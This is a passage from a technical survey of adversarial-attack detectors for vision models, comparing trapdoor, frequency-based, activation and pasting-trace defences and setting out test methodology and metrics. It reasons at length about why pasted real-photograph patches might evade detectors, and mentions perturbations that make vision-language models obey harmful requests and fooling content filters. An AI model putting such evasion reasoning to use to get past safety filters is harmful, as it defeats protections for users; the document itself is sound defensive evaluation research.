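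The trapdoor defence is the clearest case of an assumption about how an attack was made, because it works only if the attacker searches on a network that has the trapdoor. An attacker who has the deployed weights will meet the trapdoor even without knowing about the defence. A test is also defence-unaware if the tester builds the attack on the original network, from before the defender trained the trapdoor into it. But the trapdoor has no chance to work in that test, because nothing in the original network draws the search towards the secret pattern.

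### The spatial-frequency detector

Other detectors measure the image itself instead of the classifier's response. Wang and colleagues' detector is based on splitting an image into patterns of different fineness and location. The terms "defence-unaware" and "defence-aware" also come from them.

Wang and colleagues observe that most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies. They conjecture that adversarial perturbations very probably don't follow this pattern, because nothing in the usual attack objective controls how the perturbation's energy is spread over frequencies or over the image. They acknowledge that there is no serious proof of this. The argument applies to the PGD and Carlini-Wagner objectives, which limit a perturbation's size but not its frequencies.

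The decomposition should also be additive, so that the result for *x* + δ is the result for the image *x* plus the result for the perturbation δ. Suppose the image contributes 500 to a low-frequency measurement and 1 to a high-frequency one, and the perturbation adds 3 to each. The totals are 503 and 4, so the perturbation barely changes the low-frequency measurement but makes up most of the high-frequency one.

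A Fourier transform separates frequencies well but does not show where in the image they occur. A wavelet transform shows the location better but separates frequencies less finely. Wang and colleagues chose a compromise, a family of functions called weighted Krawtchouk polynomials. The simplest of these on a line of positions *z* from 0 to *L* is

$$\bar K_0(z; P, L) = \sqrt{\binom{L}{z} P^z (1-P)^{L-z}}$$

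This is the square root of the probability of getting *z* heads in *L* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. With *L* = 100, it forms a single hump around position 25 if *P* = 0.25 and around position 50 if *P* = 0.5, so *P* controls location. Later members of the family cross zero more often, the *n*-th one *n* times, so *n* controls frequency. Multiplying a horizontal function *a<sub>n</sub>* by a vertical one *b<sub>m</sub>* gives a two-dimensional pattern, and for an image *f* the coefficient

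$$c_{nm} = \sum_{x,y} f(x,y)\, a_n(x)\, b_m(y)$$

measures how much of the pattern the image contains.

A 224 by 224 pixel image has tens of thousands of such coefficients for each choice of location, which is too many to use separately. The detector groups them into bands by the distance √(*n*² + *m*²) and adds up the coefficients in each band. With ten bands, each would be about 32 wide, so the coefficient with *n* = 30 and *m* = 40, at distance 50, would fall in the second. The sums for all bands and locations form the image's feature vector. Optional steps give more weight to the bands that change most under attack and drop features that are little help in telling whether an image is clean.

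A support vector machine (SVM), the only part of the detector that learns from data, classifies each image as clean or attacked. It learns a boundary between the feature vectors of clean and attacked training images, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The detector returns 1 if a new image's vector falls on the attacked side and 0 otherwise.

A secret key determines which frequencies and locations the detector uses, so that a defence-aware attacker can't easily tell where to hide a perturbation. More secrecy means randomly leaving out more of the candidate frequencies and locations, which lowers accuracy. The key doesn't help against a defence-unaware attack, because such an attack doesn't try to avoid any frequency band.

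On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector for each combination of five classifiers and three gradient attacks. Accuracy ranged from 81.2% for PGD on VGG-16 to 99.0% for the fast gradient sign method on the transformer Swin-B. For the basic iterative method (PGD without the random start) on VGG-16, the detector caught 87.4% of the attacked images. Its overall accuracy was 81.7% on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so it must also have flagged about 24% of the clean ones, which is a problem in practice.

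Ordinary noise and compression can also set off a detector that looks for noise. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by adding noisy and compressed images to the training set and labelling them clean. On ImageNet, accuracy was 88.6% when the clean set included images with Gaussian noise, compared with 91.0% when it contained only unaltered images. So the detector can learn to tell some harmless noise from adversarial noise. They state that the detector is not suited to perturbations that don't resemble noise, such as recolouring.

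### Invariance in the mathematical sense

In a related project with several of the same researchers, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Invariance for Robust and Interpretable Vision Tasks at Larger Scales*, use the strict definition. A representation *R* is invariant to a transformation *D* if

$$R(D(f)) = R(f)$$

for every image *f*. It is equivariant if *R*(*D*(*f*)) = *D*(*R*(*f*)), which means that transforming the image transforms the representation in the same way. If someone shifts a photograph ten pixels to the right, an equivariant map of its edges also shifts ten pixels, while an invariant count of the edges stays the same.

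Their basic measurement resembles a Krawtchouk coefficient, but its patterns are defined by distance and angle around a point. Rotating the image about that point by an angle φ multiplies the coefficient by *e*<sup>*im*φ</sup>, where *m* is the number of times the pattern repeats around the circle. This factor is a complex number of length one, so the coefficient's length does not change:

$$|c_{nm}(f_\phi)| = |e^{im\phi}\, c_{nm}(f)| = |c_{nm}(f)|$$

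For instance, when *m* = 1, a quarter turn changes a coefficient of 3 + 4*i* to −4 + 3*i*, and both have length 5.

A few invariants of this kind discard too much information to distinguish complicated images. Qi and colleagues therefore stack the measurements in layers, as a convolutional network does, but with fixed patterns in place of learned filters. The intermediate layers are equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, so they keep information about where things are. Only the last layer pools over all positions to obtain invariant features. A search then selects the features useful for the task. Qi and colleagues used the method to detect both adversarial perturbations and AI-generated images.

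Geometrically invariant features stay the same when an image is rotated or reflected, so a detector that uses them should give the same result on an attacked image after either change. This invariance does not by itself reveal an attack, because the features must also change when an attacker adds a perturbation. Whether they separate clean from attacked images depends on which attacks the detector learned from.

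### FeatureLens

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks using 51 simple measurements of an image's pixels, without access to the classifier under attack. Nine describe frequencies, including the shares of energy in the low, middle and high bands and how evenly the energy is spread. Another 39 describe gradients, meaning differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels rather than the gradient of a loss. These include a 36-bin histogram of the directions of the differences. The remaining three measure the density of edges, the strength of texture, and how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

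Yang and colleagues rescale each number by its mean and standard deviation and pass the 51 results to a small classifier. They tried an SVM, a two-layer neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when they tested on the same attack they had trained on, and XGBoost averaged about 95% when they tested on a different one. The frequency measurements and some of the gradient measurements influenced XGBoost's decisions most.

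The two accompanying theorems are weaker than they sound, so the case for FeatureLens rests on its experiments. The first theorem is that a perturbation moves an image in feature space by at least the combined change in two of the features. This is true of any list of numbers, and it doesn't show that either feature changes. The second is that a linear classifier can separate a clean image from its attacked version if the two are far enough apart. The proof uses a boundary halfway between these two images, but a detector needs one boundary that works for all images.

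The four main attacks in those experiments were all optimised: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and a ready-made collection of images called DAmageNet. Yang and colleagues describe DAmageNet as "naturally adversarial", which is misleading because its images are ImageNet photographs perturbed by an optimised transfer attack. They also say that they kept DAmageNet out of training, yet they report results for detectors trained on it.

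A further test used perturbations meant to make vision-language models obey harmful requests. FeatureLens's accuracy was 86.8% with a perturbation budget of 16/255, 92.4% with 32/255, 94.8% with 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. Accuracy would be expected to rise with the budget if the detector measures the trace a perturbation leaves in the pixels. FeatureLens has no information about the classifier's label, so it cannot distinguish an image that fools the classifier from a harmless one with the same pixel statistics.

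### The assumptions side by side

The table groups the defences by what each one makes an assumption about. NeuroTrace falls under both headings because it measures the network's response but used optimised attacks to learn what an abnormal response looks like.

| Detector or defence | Measured quantity | Assumption about attacks | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Activations in each layer, and how they lead to the next layer's | A wrong label requires activations that clean images rarely produce | What the attack does |
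| NeuroTrace | Graph of activations and the weights that connect them | Attacks disturb the flow of information as the training attacks did | Both |
| SentiNet | Labels changed by the influential region, with noise as a control | The attack is confined, influential and universal | What the attack does |
| Jujutsu | Whether the label follows the region into two other images, and whether it survives repair | The same, and damage to the patch breaks its effect | What the attack does |
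| Feature norm clipping | Length of the activation vector at each position | A small patch prevails through very large activations | What the attack does |
| Trapdoor detection | Similarity to the activations of a planted pattern | The attacker's search finds the planted shortcut | How it was made |
| Spatial-frequency detector | Krawtchouk coefficients, added up by frequency band | The attack objective leaves frequencies and locations uncontrolled, so the result resembles noise | How it was made |
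| Hierarchical invariance | Layered image features that ignore shifts, rotations and reflections | Attacks leave a trace in the selected features | How it was made |
| FeatureLens | 51 statistics of frequency, gradient, edge, texture and distance from normal images | Perturbations shift these statistics as the training attacks did | How it was made |

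## Why attacks made without optimisation can pass these detectors

Trapdoor detection, the spatial-frequency detector and FeatureLens all look for something that an attacker's search leaves behind. An attacker who runs no search may leave nothing of the kind, and could then get past a detector that stops much stronger attacks. The argument has three steps:

1. Optimisation shifts a measurable statistic as a side effect. The attacker's objective asks only for a wrong label and a small or confined change, so the search can settle on pixel patterns that photographs rarely contain.
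2. The defender tunes the detector to that shift, by choosing measurements that separate clean images from optimised attacks and placing a threshold between the two groups.
3. A piece of a real photograph has roughly the statistics of other photographs. The detector therefore flags an image that contains it only a little more often than it flags clean images.

The first step of the argument is the unproven conjecture behind the spatial-frequency detector. Wang and colleagues also give a precedent for the rest. Earlier detectors relied on a few high-frequency measurements and became less accurate once researchers devised low-frequency perturbations. Those perturbations were still optimised, but they lacked the trace that the detectors measured.

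### A worked example

Suppose a detector computes one number for each image, and that this number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for clean images. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5%. Optimised attacks have the same spread but a mean of 3, and real-image attacks have a mean of 0.3. Suppose also that the optimised attack fools the undefended classifier on 95% of images and the real-image attack on only 20%, and that success is independent of the statistic. (All these numbers are invented.)

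| | Optimised attack | Real-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the statistic | 3 | 0.3 |
| Success without a detector | 95% | 20% |
| Flagged by the detector | 91% | 9% |
| Successful and not flagged | 8% | 18% |

The last row is the success rate times the share of images the detector misses, or 0.95 × 0.088 for the optimised attack and 0.20 × 0.911 for the real-image attack. The real-image attack succeeds about a fifth as often as the optimised attack without the detector, but more than twice as often with it. With the detector, it would match the optimised attack even if it fooled the classifier on only 9% of images.

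This reversal depends on the threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33 and the detector flags only 75% of the optimised attacks. About 24% of optimised attacks then succeed unflagged, compared with 20% of real-image attacks, so the optimised attack is again the more successful. The argument therefore applies best to detectors that flag nearly all optimised attacks.

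Success may not be independent of the statistic either. Vivid, highly textured photographs might both fool the classifier more often and score as more abnormal on the detector. Suppose the successful real-image attacks have a mean of 1.5 and the failed ones a mean of 0. The overall mean is still 0.3, but the detector flags 44% of the successes, and the last figure in the table falls from 18% to 11%. If the successes had a mean above about 1.9, the real-image attack would no longer be ahead.

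The defender needs a different measurement, because moving the threshold can't solve the problem. To catch half of the real-image attacks in the original example, the defender would have to lower the threshold to 0.3, which would also flag 38% of clean images.

### Detectors that look for traces of a search

The argument is strongest for trapdoor detection, because only a search is likely to find the planted shortcut. An attacker who pastes in a photograph runs no search, and the photograph is unlikely to produce the trapdoor's activations by chance. SNAFUE might be an exception, because it shortlists photographs whose activations resemble those of optimised patches. On a network with a trapdoor, the shortlist could favour photographs whose activations also resemble the trapdoor's.

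It is less clear whether these attacks can pass the spatial-frequency detector. A pasted photograph still has most of its energy at low frequencies. But Wang and colleagues also measure where each frequency occurs, and they give artificial high-frequency content in a naturally smooth region as an example of a telling difference. A photograph of gravel pasted onto a clear sky comes close to that description, although a camera recorded every pixel.

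FeatureLens might miss a real-image patch because the patch is small, which has little to do with optimisation. Many of its measurements describe the whole image, and a small patch barely changes them. If edges make up 10% of a picture and 30% of a patch that covers a twentieth of it, the overall figure rises only to 11%. An optimised patch would benefit from the same dilution, so a tester who found that real-image patches passed FeatureLens would need to check optimised patches of the same size before attributing the result to the lack of optimisation.

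A lack of optimisation is not enough by itself to get an attack past these detectors. The tiled circles of the hybrid-image attack follow a fixed rule, but they cover the whole picture with a fine, regular pattern that few photographs contain, so a frequency-based detector may well flag them. The third step of the argument concerns content from real photographs, which an attack made without optimisation may not contain.

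### Detectors that test what an attack does

SentiNet and Jujutsu paste a suspicious region into other pictures and check whether the network gives them the same label. This test doesn't depend on how the region's pixels were made. Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet on backdoored networks, which an attacker has trained to give a certain label whenever a chosen object is in view. The object can be an ordinary sticker because the network has been trained to respond to it. SentiNet's average detection rate was 96.2% across backdoors, trojaning (a related attack) and adversarial patches. Both detectors should also catch a real-image patch that worked on almost every picture.

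Few real-image patches are that general. Even between similar classes, only 6.9% of SNAFUE's photographs had a success rate of at least 50%. Let *q* be the chance that a patch makes the classifier assign the patch's label to a randomly chosen held-out picture. Jujutsu raises an alarm only if two such pictures both get that label, so it detects the patch with probability *q*² if the results are independent. This probability is 90% for *q* = 0.95, 25% for *q* = 0.5 and 4% for *q* = 0.2.

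An attacker can have a low *q* and still succeed every time. Suppose someone tries a photograph on 50 pictures with the undefended classifier, finds that it works on ten, and sends only those ten. All ten fool the classifier, but *q* is still about 0.2, and Jujutsu would miss nearly all of them. Chou and colleagues found that evading SentiNet required weakening a patch until it failed on most random pictures. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants a universal patch, but not for an attacker who can choose the picture. Both defences were designed for universal patches, so an attack on a few chosen pictures is outside their stated scope.

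Jujutsu's design suggests two further weaknesses against pasted photographs. Its search for the suspicious region favours areas that are influential throughout. A photograph of an ordinary object may not be, so the search could place its box elsewhere. The repair stage may also cancel a correct alarm. Classifiers can often recognise a partly hidden object, so the classifier might still output the pasted object's label when Jujutsu blanks out only a quarter of the box. Blanking out the whole box should prevent this. Chen and colleagues used optimised patches in their tests, so both weaknesses are predictions.

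NIC detects unusual activations, so its result should depend on why the pasted photograph fools the classifier. A carton pasted onto an envelope activates the features of a carton, much as a clean picture of both objects would. NIC has probably learned to treat such scenes as normal, because photographs often contain several objects. The traffic light that turned "bee" into "fly" combines features that seldom occur together, which NIC is more likely to flag. Feature norm clipping would probably not affect either picture, since it acts only on unusually long activation vectors. But a pasted photograph that produces vectors of ordinary length is also less able to override the rest of the picture.

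### Traces of pasting

A pasted photograph has no marks of optimisation, but the pasting itself may leave detectable signs. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two of these signs to protect object detectors. A patch is usually unrelated to the scene around it, so its content is hard to predict from the neighbouring pixels. It also usually comes from a different camera, image generator or compression setting, so its image quality differs from that of its surroundings.

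PAD measures the connection between neighbouring windows *A* and *B* by their mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the pixels in *A*, and *H*(*A* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once *B* is known. PAD scores each window by its average mutual information with its neighbours and keeps the highest-scoring windows. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method, because a patch unconnected to its surroundings should score low. Mutual information can be higher in strongly textured areas because the pixels there are more uncertain, so the score may partly measure texture. A photograph with ordinary texture would then stand out less than a noisy patch.

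The quality measurement relies on JPEG compression, which turns blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients and rounds each to a multiple of some step size. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 53 becomes 50. Compressing the image again with the same step leaves the 50 unchanged, but a region previously saved with a different step might contain a 47, which would change to 50. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and maps how much each area changes. Forensic investigators use the same principle to find doctored photographs, so it can also reveal a patch cut from a real image and pasted into another. However, resizing the patch before pasting it disturbs the old coefficients, and Jing and colleagues found the quality difference less useful once a patch had been printed and photographed as part of the scene.

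One test compared PAD with SAC (Segment and Complete), which trains a network to mark the pixels of a patch and then blanks them out. The test used six natural-looking patch designs, made with a GAN, on object detectors that locate people. On the detector Faster R-CNN, PAD located 31% to 81% of the patches, depending on the design. SAC located 0% to 1.3% for five of the designs and 30% for the sixth.

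The usual score for an object detector is average precision (AP), which is high if the model finds most of the people and raises few false alarms. Averaged over the six patch designs, Faster R-CNN's AP was 65% with no defence, 66% with SAC and 84% with PAD, compared with 96% on clean images. PAD raised the AP of another model, YOLOv5s, from 35% to 63%, so the patches still did considerable damage. All six designs were optimised, but PAD's measurements don't depend on that, so these results are more relevant to pasted photographs than tests of defences trained on noise are.

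### When the pasted object is really there

An attack is supposed to cause an error, but a real-image patch doesn't always cause one. "Carton" is a fair label for an envelope with a carton pasted on it, whereas "fly" is plainly wrong for a picture of a bee and a traffic light. Clean photographs can also have more than one fair label. Chou and colleagues estimate that ImageNet has around 1.5 classes per image, though each image has only one official label.

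In the worked example, if people would accept half of the real-image attack's labels, its true success rate is 10%, and only 9% of its images are both wrong and unflagged. Its lead over the optimised attack would then almost disappear.

The doubtful cases also differ in how easily a detector can find them. A complete, recognisable carton pasted into other pictures is likely to change their label to its own, as the Chihuahua did in Jujutsu's false alarm, so SentiNet and Jujutsu have a good chance of catching it. The traffic light works only with something that already looks a little like a fly, so they are more likely to miss it. The clearest errors may therefore be the hardest for these two detectors to find, and a test made up mostly of complete target objects would make the detectors look better than they are.

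Whether a label is wrong also depends on what the classifier is for. A content filter has to detect whether a picture contains anything forbidden. If someone adds a harmless photograph to a pornographic picture and the filter passes the combined image, the filter has failed, even if it has correctly identified the harmless part.

### Natural-looking patches and person detectors

Much of the apparent evidence for the argument comes from naturalistic patches, which are still made by optimisation. A defence that misses them has failed on patches that look unfamiliar to it. This failure doesn't show that the defence detects optimisation, or that it would miss a real photograph.

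The largest comparison is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 benchmark that covers 11 defences, 13 attacks, 11 object detectors and 94,000 images. Every patch in it is optimised. The table gives the average precision (AP) for people after some of the attacks, in per cent. NAPGuard is a model trained to find patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't resemble clean images.

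| Attack | Appearance | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Noise-like | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| AdvPatch | Noise-like | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| GNAP (GAN) | Natural | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| DM-NAP (diffusion) | Natural | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

The natural patches were much weaker, so the defences had less damage to repair. But this does not explain why SAC recovered only 0.2 points against the diffusion patches, when PAD recovered 13. PAD, which measures signs of pasting, had the largest gain on both natural patches. However, it took about 30 seconds per image, and it tended to mistake people for patches in photographs of printed patches.

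Researchers had commonly attributed such failures to frequency, because they thought a natural patch had high frequencies like those of its surroundings. In the benchmark, however, the high frequencies of natural and noise-like patches differed little. The patches were also compared by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. The noise-like patches were close to one another, and the natural ones were further away. On this account, the defences fail because their training data contained nothing similar to the natural patches.

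Retraining supports this explanation. After training on part of the benchmark's collection, SAC's AP against the diffusion patches rose from 68.5% to 76.5%, and NAPGuard's rose from 71.4% to 85.7%. Both also improved on two types of patch left out of the training data. This fits the second step of the evasion argument, that a detector reflects the attacks used to build it, but calls for caution about the third, because defenders can learn to recognise natural-looking patches. Real photographs used as patches may be harder to detect, because a model trained to flag ordinary photographic content will also tend to flag clean images.

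Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark's diffusion patches in *Diffusion to Confusion*, and their results show the reversal from the worked example in a real system. They attacked the person detector YOLOv2 and scored it against its own output on clean images, so it would score 100% without an attack.

| Patch | Score without SAC (%) | Score with SAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-like | 2.7 | 24.5 |
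| Natural, from a GAN | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Natural, from a diffusion model | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The noise-like patch did the most damage without SAC but the least with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that SAC misses their patches because it was trained on noise-like ones.

They also tested an unoptimised generated picture, though not against SAC. Averaged over nine object detectors, the score was 73% with a patch of random noise, 66% with the unoptimised picture and 32% with a patch optimised on all nine. The unoptimised picture was only slightly more harmful than noise, so although a natural appearance helped the optimised patches get past SAC, it did little to fool the object detectors. Optimisation caused half of the total damage.

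### A spectral defence that holds

The frequency-based defence in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has done well against natural patches. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues behind the hybrid-image attack.) The defence detects areas of strong local contrast. For each block of two by two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates the contrast between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals, then combines these into one intensity. It averages the intensity over nine neighbouring blocks, blurs any area above 0.17, and repeats this at coarser scales with higher thresholds.

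Suppose the straight border of a pasted photograph makes the brightness jump by 0.4 along a line that runs through one column of blocks. The intensity is 0.4 in that column and zero on both sides, so averaging it with its neighbours gives about 0.13, and the defence leaves the border unblurred. If a texture has an intensity of 0.4 in every block, the average is also 0.4, and the defence blurs it. The measurement responds to continuous strong texture, whether it came from an optimiser or a camera, so the defence is likely to miss a mildly textured photograph and blur a very busy one.

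Zhang and colleagues also compared optimised patches with 16 pieces cut at random from ordinary photographs. The photographic pieces had clearly lower intensities at five of the six scales. This directly supports the third step of the argument, but the support is limited because the sample was small and the pieces were not selected to fool a model. Pieces that fool a model more effectively might be less ordinary.

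The defended Faster R-CNN had an AP between 89.6% and 92.7% against five natural patches made with a GAN, compared with 96.1% on clean images. But this system combined blurring with adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues give no results for these patches without the defence or with the blurring alone. In Jing and colleagues' tests, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP between 48% and 74% against natural patches made by the same GAN method. The combined defence therefore probably helped, but the blurring may have contributed little.

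### An unoptimised image against a robot

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested an unoptimised attack on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They inserted a picture of a robot gripper into the camera image and compared it with a patch optimised to disturb the robot's movements.

With the π0.5 model, the robot completed 54.4% of its tasks when there was no attack. When a patch appeared ten times during each task, the rate fell to 26.0% with the optimised patch and 4.4% with the gripper picture. When the patch appeared only three times, the rates were 46.8% and 30.4%. An unoptimised image can do more damage than an optimised one if its content matters to the task. A second gripper is likely to confuse a robot that has to track its own gripper, but a photograph of a flower would not confuse an image classifier in this way.

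Horiba and colleagues detect attacks with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained one probe on the optimised patch and another on the gripper picture. Each probe caught every frame containing the patch it was trained on, but the gripper probe had a false positive rate of 9.45%, compared with 1.47% for the other. This difference is to be expected from the evasion argument, because clean frames already show a gripper and are therefore harder to tell from attacked ones.

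Horiba and colleagues report no result for the probe trained on the optimised patch when it is run on the gripper picture, so the experiment does not show that an unoptimised image gets past a detector built for optimised patches. They did run this probe on three plain patches, and it flagged 5.7% of frames with a white patch, 2.2% with a black one and 100% with random noise. The noise was not optimised either, so the probe had evidently learned to recognise a noisy appearance. It might therefore miss a clean picture of a gripper, but a gripper is much more complicated than a white square, so the result for the white patch may not carry over.

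### What has been measured on classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also tested their spectral defence on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 image classifier. They used patches of Brown and colleagues' type, covering 10% of the image, with five target labels. Without the blurring, the patches produced their target label on 24% to 84% of images. With it, the rate was below 1% for three labels, 12.5% for "umbrella" and 21% for "balloon". All these patches were optimised, as were those that Chou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used to test their defences on uncompromised classifiers.

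The case that real-image patches can pass a classifier's detector therefore rests mainly on reasoning about each detector and on results from person detectors and robots. The person-detector results are also less varied than one would expect from the number of studies, because the benchmark, PAD, the spectral defence and Lin and colleagues' comparison all use natural patches from the same GAN method. Together, the reasoning and results give good reason to expect that a defence trained only on noise-like patches will miss patches that look different, but much less reason to expect that a classifier's detector will flag a pasted photograph hardly more often than a clean image, especially if the detector tests the patch's effect or looks for signs of pasting.

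## Running the test and counting the results

The attack images in a defence-unaware test must be finished before any of them reaches the defence. This determines the order of the steps:

1. Write down what the attacker knows, wants and may change. For example, the attacker might have every weight of the undefended classifier, know nothing about the detector, want one chosen label, and be allowed one patch covering 5% of the image.
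2. Collect images that the undefended classifier labels correctly, and build the attacks on that classifier. An image that it already gets wrong could count as a success without any attack.
3. Confirm that the attacks work on the undefended classifier, and record which ones succeed.
4. Set the detector's threshold on clean images that play no part in training the detector or in the final test.
5. Run each attack image through the defended system once, and change nothing in response to the output.
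6. Count the results separately for each type of attack.

Carlini and colleagues wrote their checklist for defence-aware tests, but several of its checks are useful in step 3. An iterated attack should beat a one-step attack, a larger perturbation budget should never lower the success rate, and the attack should use enough steps that doubling them makes no difference. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should eventually succeed every time. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. An attack that fails these checks is probably badly tuned, and the defence would get credit for stopping it.

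The first check applies only to the model on which the attacker built the images. In the large transfer comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the one-step attack did better than the iterated one on unfamiliar models. Most of the checks also don't apply to a real-image patch, which has no steps to double. For such a patch, the tester should report how many photographs they considered and how they chose the best one.

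Clean and attacked images should go through the same resizing and be saved in the same file format. If the clean images are JPEG files and the attacked ones are not, a detector may separate them by compression traces alone.

### Detection, false positives and attack success

Suppose the undefended classifier labels 900 test images correctly. The tester attacks all of them, and 720 of the attacks succeed on that classifier. The detector then processes the 900 attacked images and the 900 clean originals:

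| Images | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 648 | 72 | 720 |
| Failed attacks | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Clean originals | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked images that the detector flags. It is 648/720, or 90%, over successful attacks and 748/900, or 83%, over all attempts. The first figure is more relevant to security, because an untargeted attack that fails leaves the correct label in place. The false positive rate is 45/900, or 5%.

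Attack success under defence is the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and escape the detector:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(1-d_i)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if attack *i* produces the label the attacker wants and 0 otherwise, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the detector flags the image. In the example, the result is 72/900, or 8%, compared with 80% without the detector. If the defence alters the image or replaces the classifier, *s<sub>i</sub>* has to be based on the label the defended system returns, since the attack may not work on that system.

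A low final success rate can result from a weak attack. If an attack fools the undefended classifier on only 10% of images and the detector flags half of those, the final success rate is 5%. If another attack fools the classifier on 80% of images and its detector misses a tenth of those, the final rate is 8%. The 5% looks better for the defender, although the first detector missed a much larger share of the successful attacks. Reports should therefore always give the undefended success rate beside the defended one.

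Because of sampling error, 72 successes out of 900 could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 6% to 10%, so a difference of one percentage point between two detectors means very little.

Whether a false positive rate of 5% is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If 100 images out of 100,000 are attacks, this detector flags about 83 of them along with 4,995 clean images, so fewer than 2% of the images it flags are attacks.

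All these rates depend on the threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one for any defence that rejects inputs. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher on the detector than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three clean images score 1, 2 and 4 and three attacked ones score 3, 5 and 6, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

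The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But a deployed detector must have one, and the AUC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that reject half of all clean images.

### A threshold set on the wrong images

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026) includes a case of bad calibration. Its images contain large, visible perturbations that make the object hard for people to recognise, while the classifier still labels it correctly. They are therefore not attacks in the sense used here, but a detector's threshold works the same way whatever the images are.

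The detector in question measures how far an image's activations *v*, taken from the layer just before the logits, are from those of clean images. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(v)^2 = (v-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (v-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average of the clean activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. A small departure from μ counts heavily if it is in a direction in which clean images hardly differ. One version of the detector fits a separate covariance matrix for each class.

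When its threshold was set on the same clean images used to estimate μ and Σ, this version flagged 100% of the images from a defence-aware attack, however the attacker balanced keeping the label against evading detection. It also flagged 77% of clean images not used in the fitting. Its apparent ability to withstand such an attacker, unique among detectors of its kind, depended on a threshold that rejected most clean images. With a new threshold set on held-out clean images, the false positive rate fell to 4%. The detector then flagged none of the defence-aware images, though it still caught 95% of those made without knowledge of it.

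The error arises because a covariance matrix fits the images it was estimated from better than it fits new ones. Suppose a detector uses 512 activations and estimates Σ from 1,000 clean images. If the activations are normally distributed, the average squared distance is about 512 for those 1,000 images but about 1,050 for new images from the same distribution. A threshold just above the distances of the original images will therefore reject most of the new ones. Fitting a separate matrix for each class makes this worse, because each matrix is estimated from fewer images.

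A tester therefore needs three separate sets of clean images: one to train the detector, one to set the threshold, and one to measure the false positive rate. The second set must be fairly large. If the tester sets the threshold to flag 5% of that set, the true false positive rate will usually be between 2% and 8% with 200 images, and between 4% and 6% with 2,000.

### The worst case for each image

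A test with several attacks produces several success rates, and there is more than one way to combine them. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging over images. Let *X* be the set of test images and *A* the set of attacks, and let *r*(*a*(*x*)) be 0 if attack *a* on image *x* succeeds without being flagged and 1 otherwise. The robustness of the defended system is then

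$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r(a(x))$$

An image counts as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose three attacks succeed without being flagged on 72, 54 and 36 of the 900 images, or 8%, 6% and 4%. The per-image failure rate is 18% (162/900) if the three attacks succeed on entirely different images, and 8% if the weaker attacks succeed only where the strongest one does. It can never be lower than the strongest attack's rate, so the 6% average across attacks understates it.

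Carlini and colleagues say that the two are often very close in practice. This is less likely to be true of a set of attacks that mixes gradient attacks with pasted photographs, because the two kinds of attack may well succeed on different images. PGD should do best on images that are already close to another class, whereas the effect of a pasted photograph depends on how its content combines with the scene.

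The per-image worst case also makes defences easier to compare. If one defence does better against PGD and another against patches, we can't tell from the separate rates which is more robust overall, but we can use the per-image worst case to rank them on the same set of attacks. Adding attacks to the set can worsen this figure but never improve it, so figures from papers that used different sets are not comparable.

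Only someone with the detector's verdicts can tell which of the three attacks got through on a given image, and the attacker is supposed to know nothing about the defence. The 18% is therefore the tester's calculated limit, which an attacker could reach only by sending all three versions of every image. If allowed to send only one version, the attacker would have to choose it by the undefended classifier's score, and would usually do worse.

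The number of candidates tried per image matters a great deal for real-image patches, because they are so easy to produce. If each of 50 pasted photographs has an independent 5% chance of succeeding unflagged, at least one will succeed unflagged on 92% of images. The tester should decide in advance how many candidates may reach the detector for each image, and also report a single-submission result.

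### Attacks missing from the detector's training

A supervised detector learns from attacked images, so good results on the attack it was trained on are weak evidence that it will detect others. Researchers usually check whether it does by training it on one attack and testing it on others.

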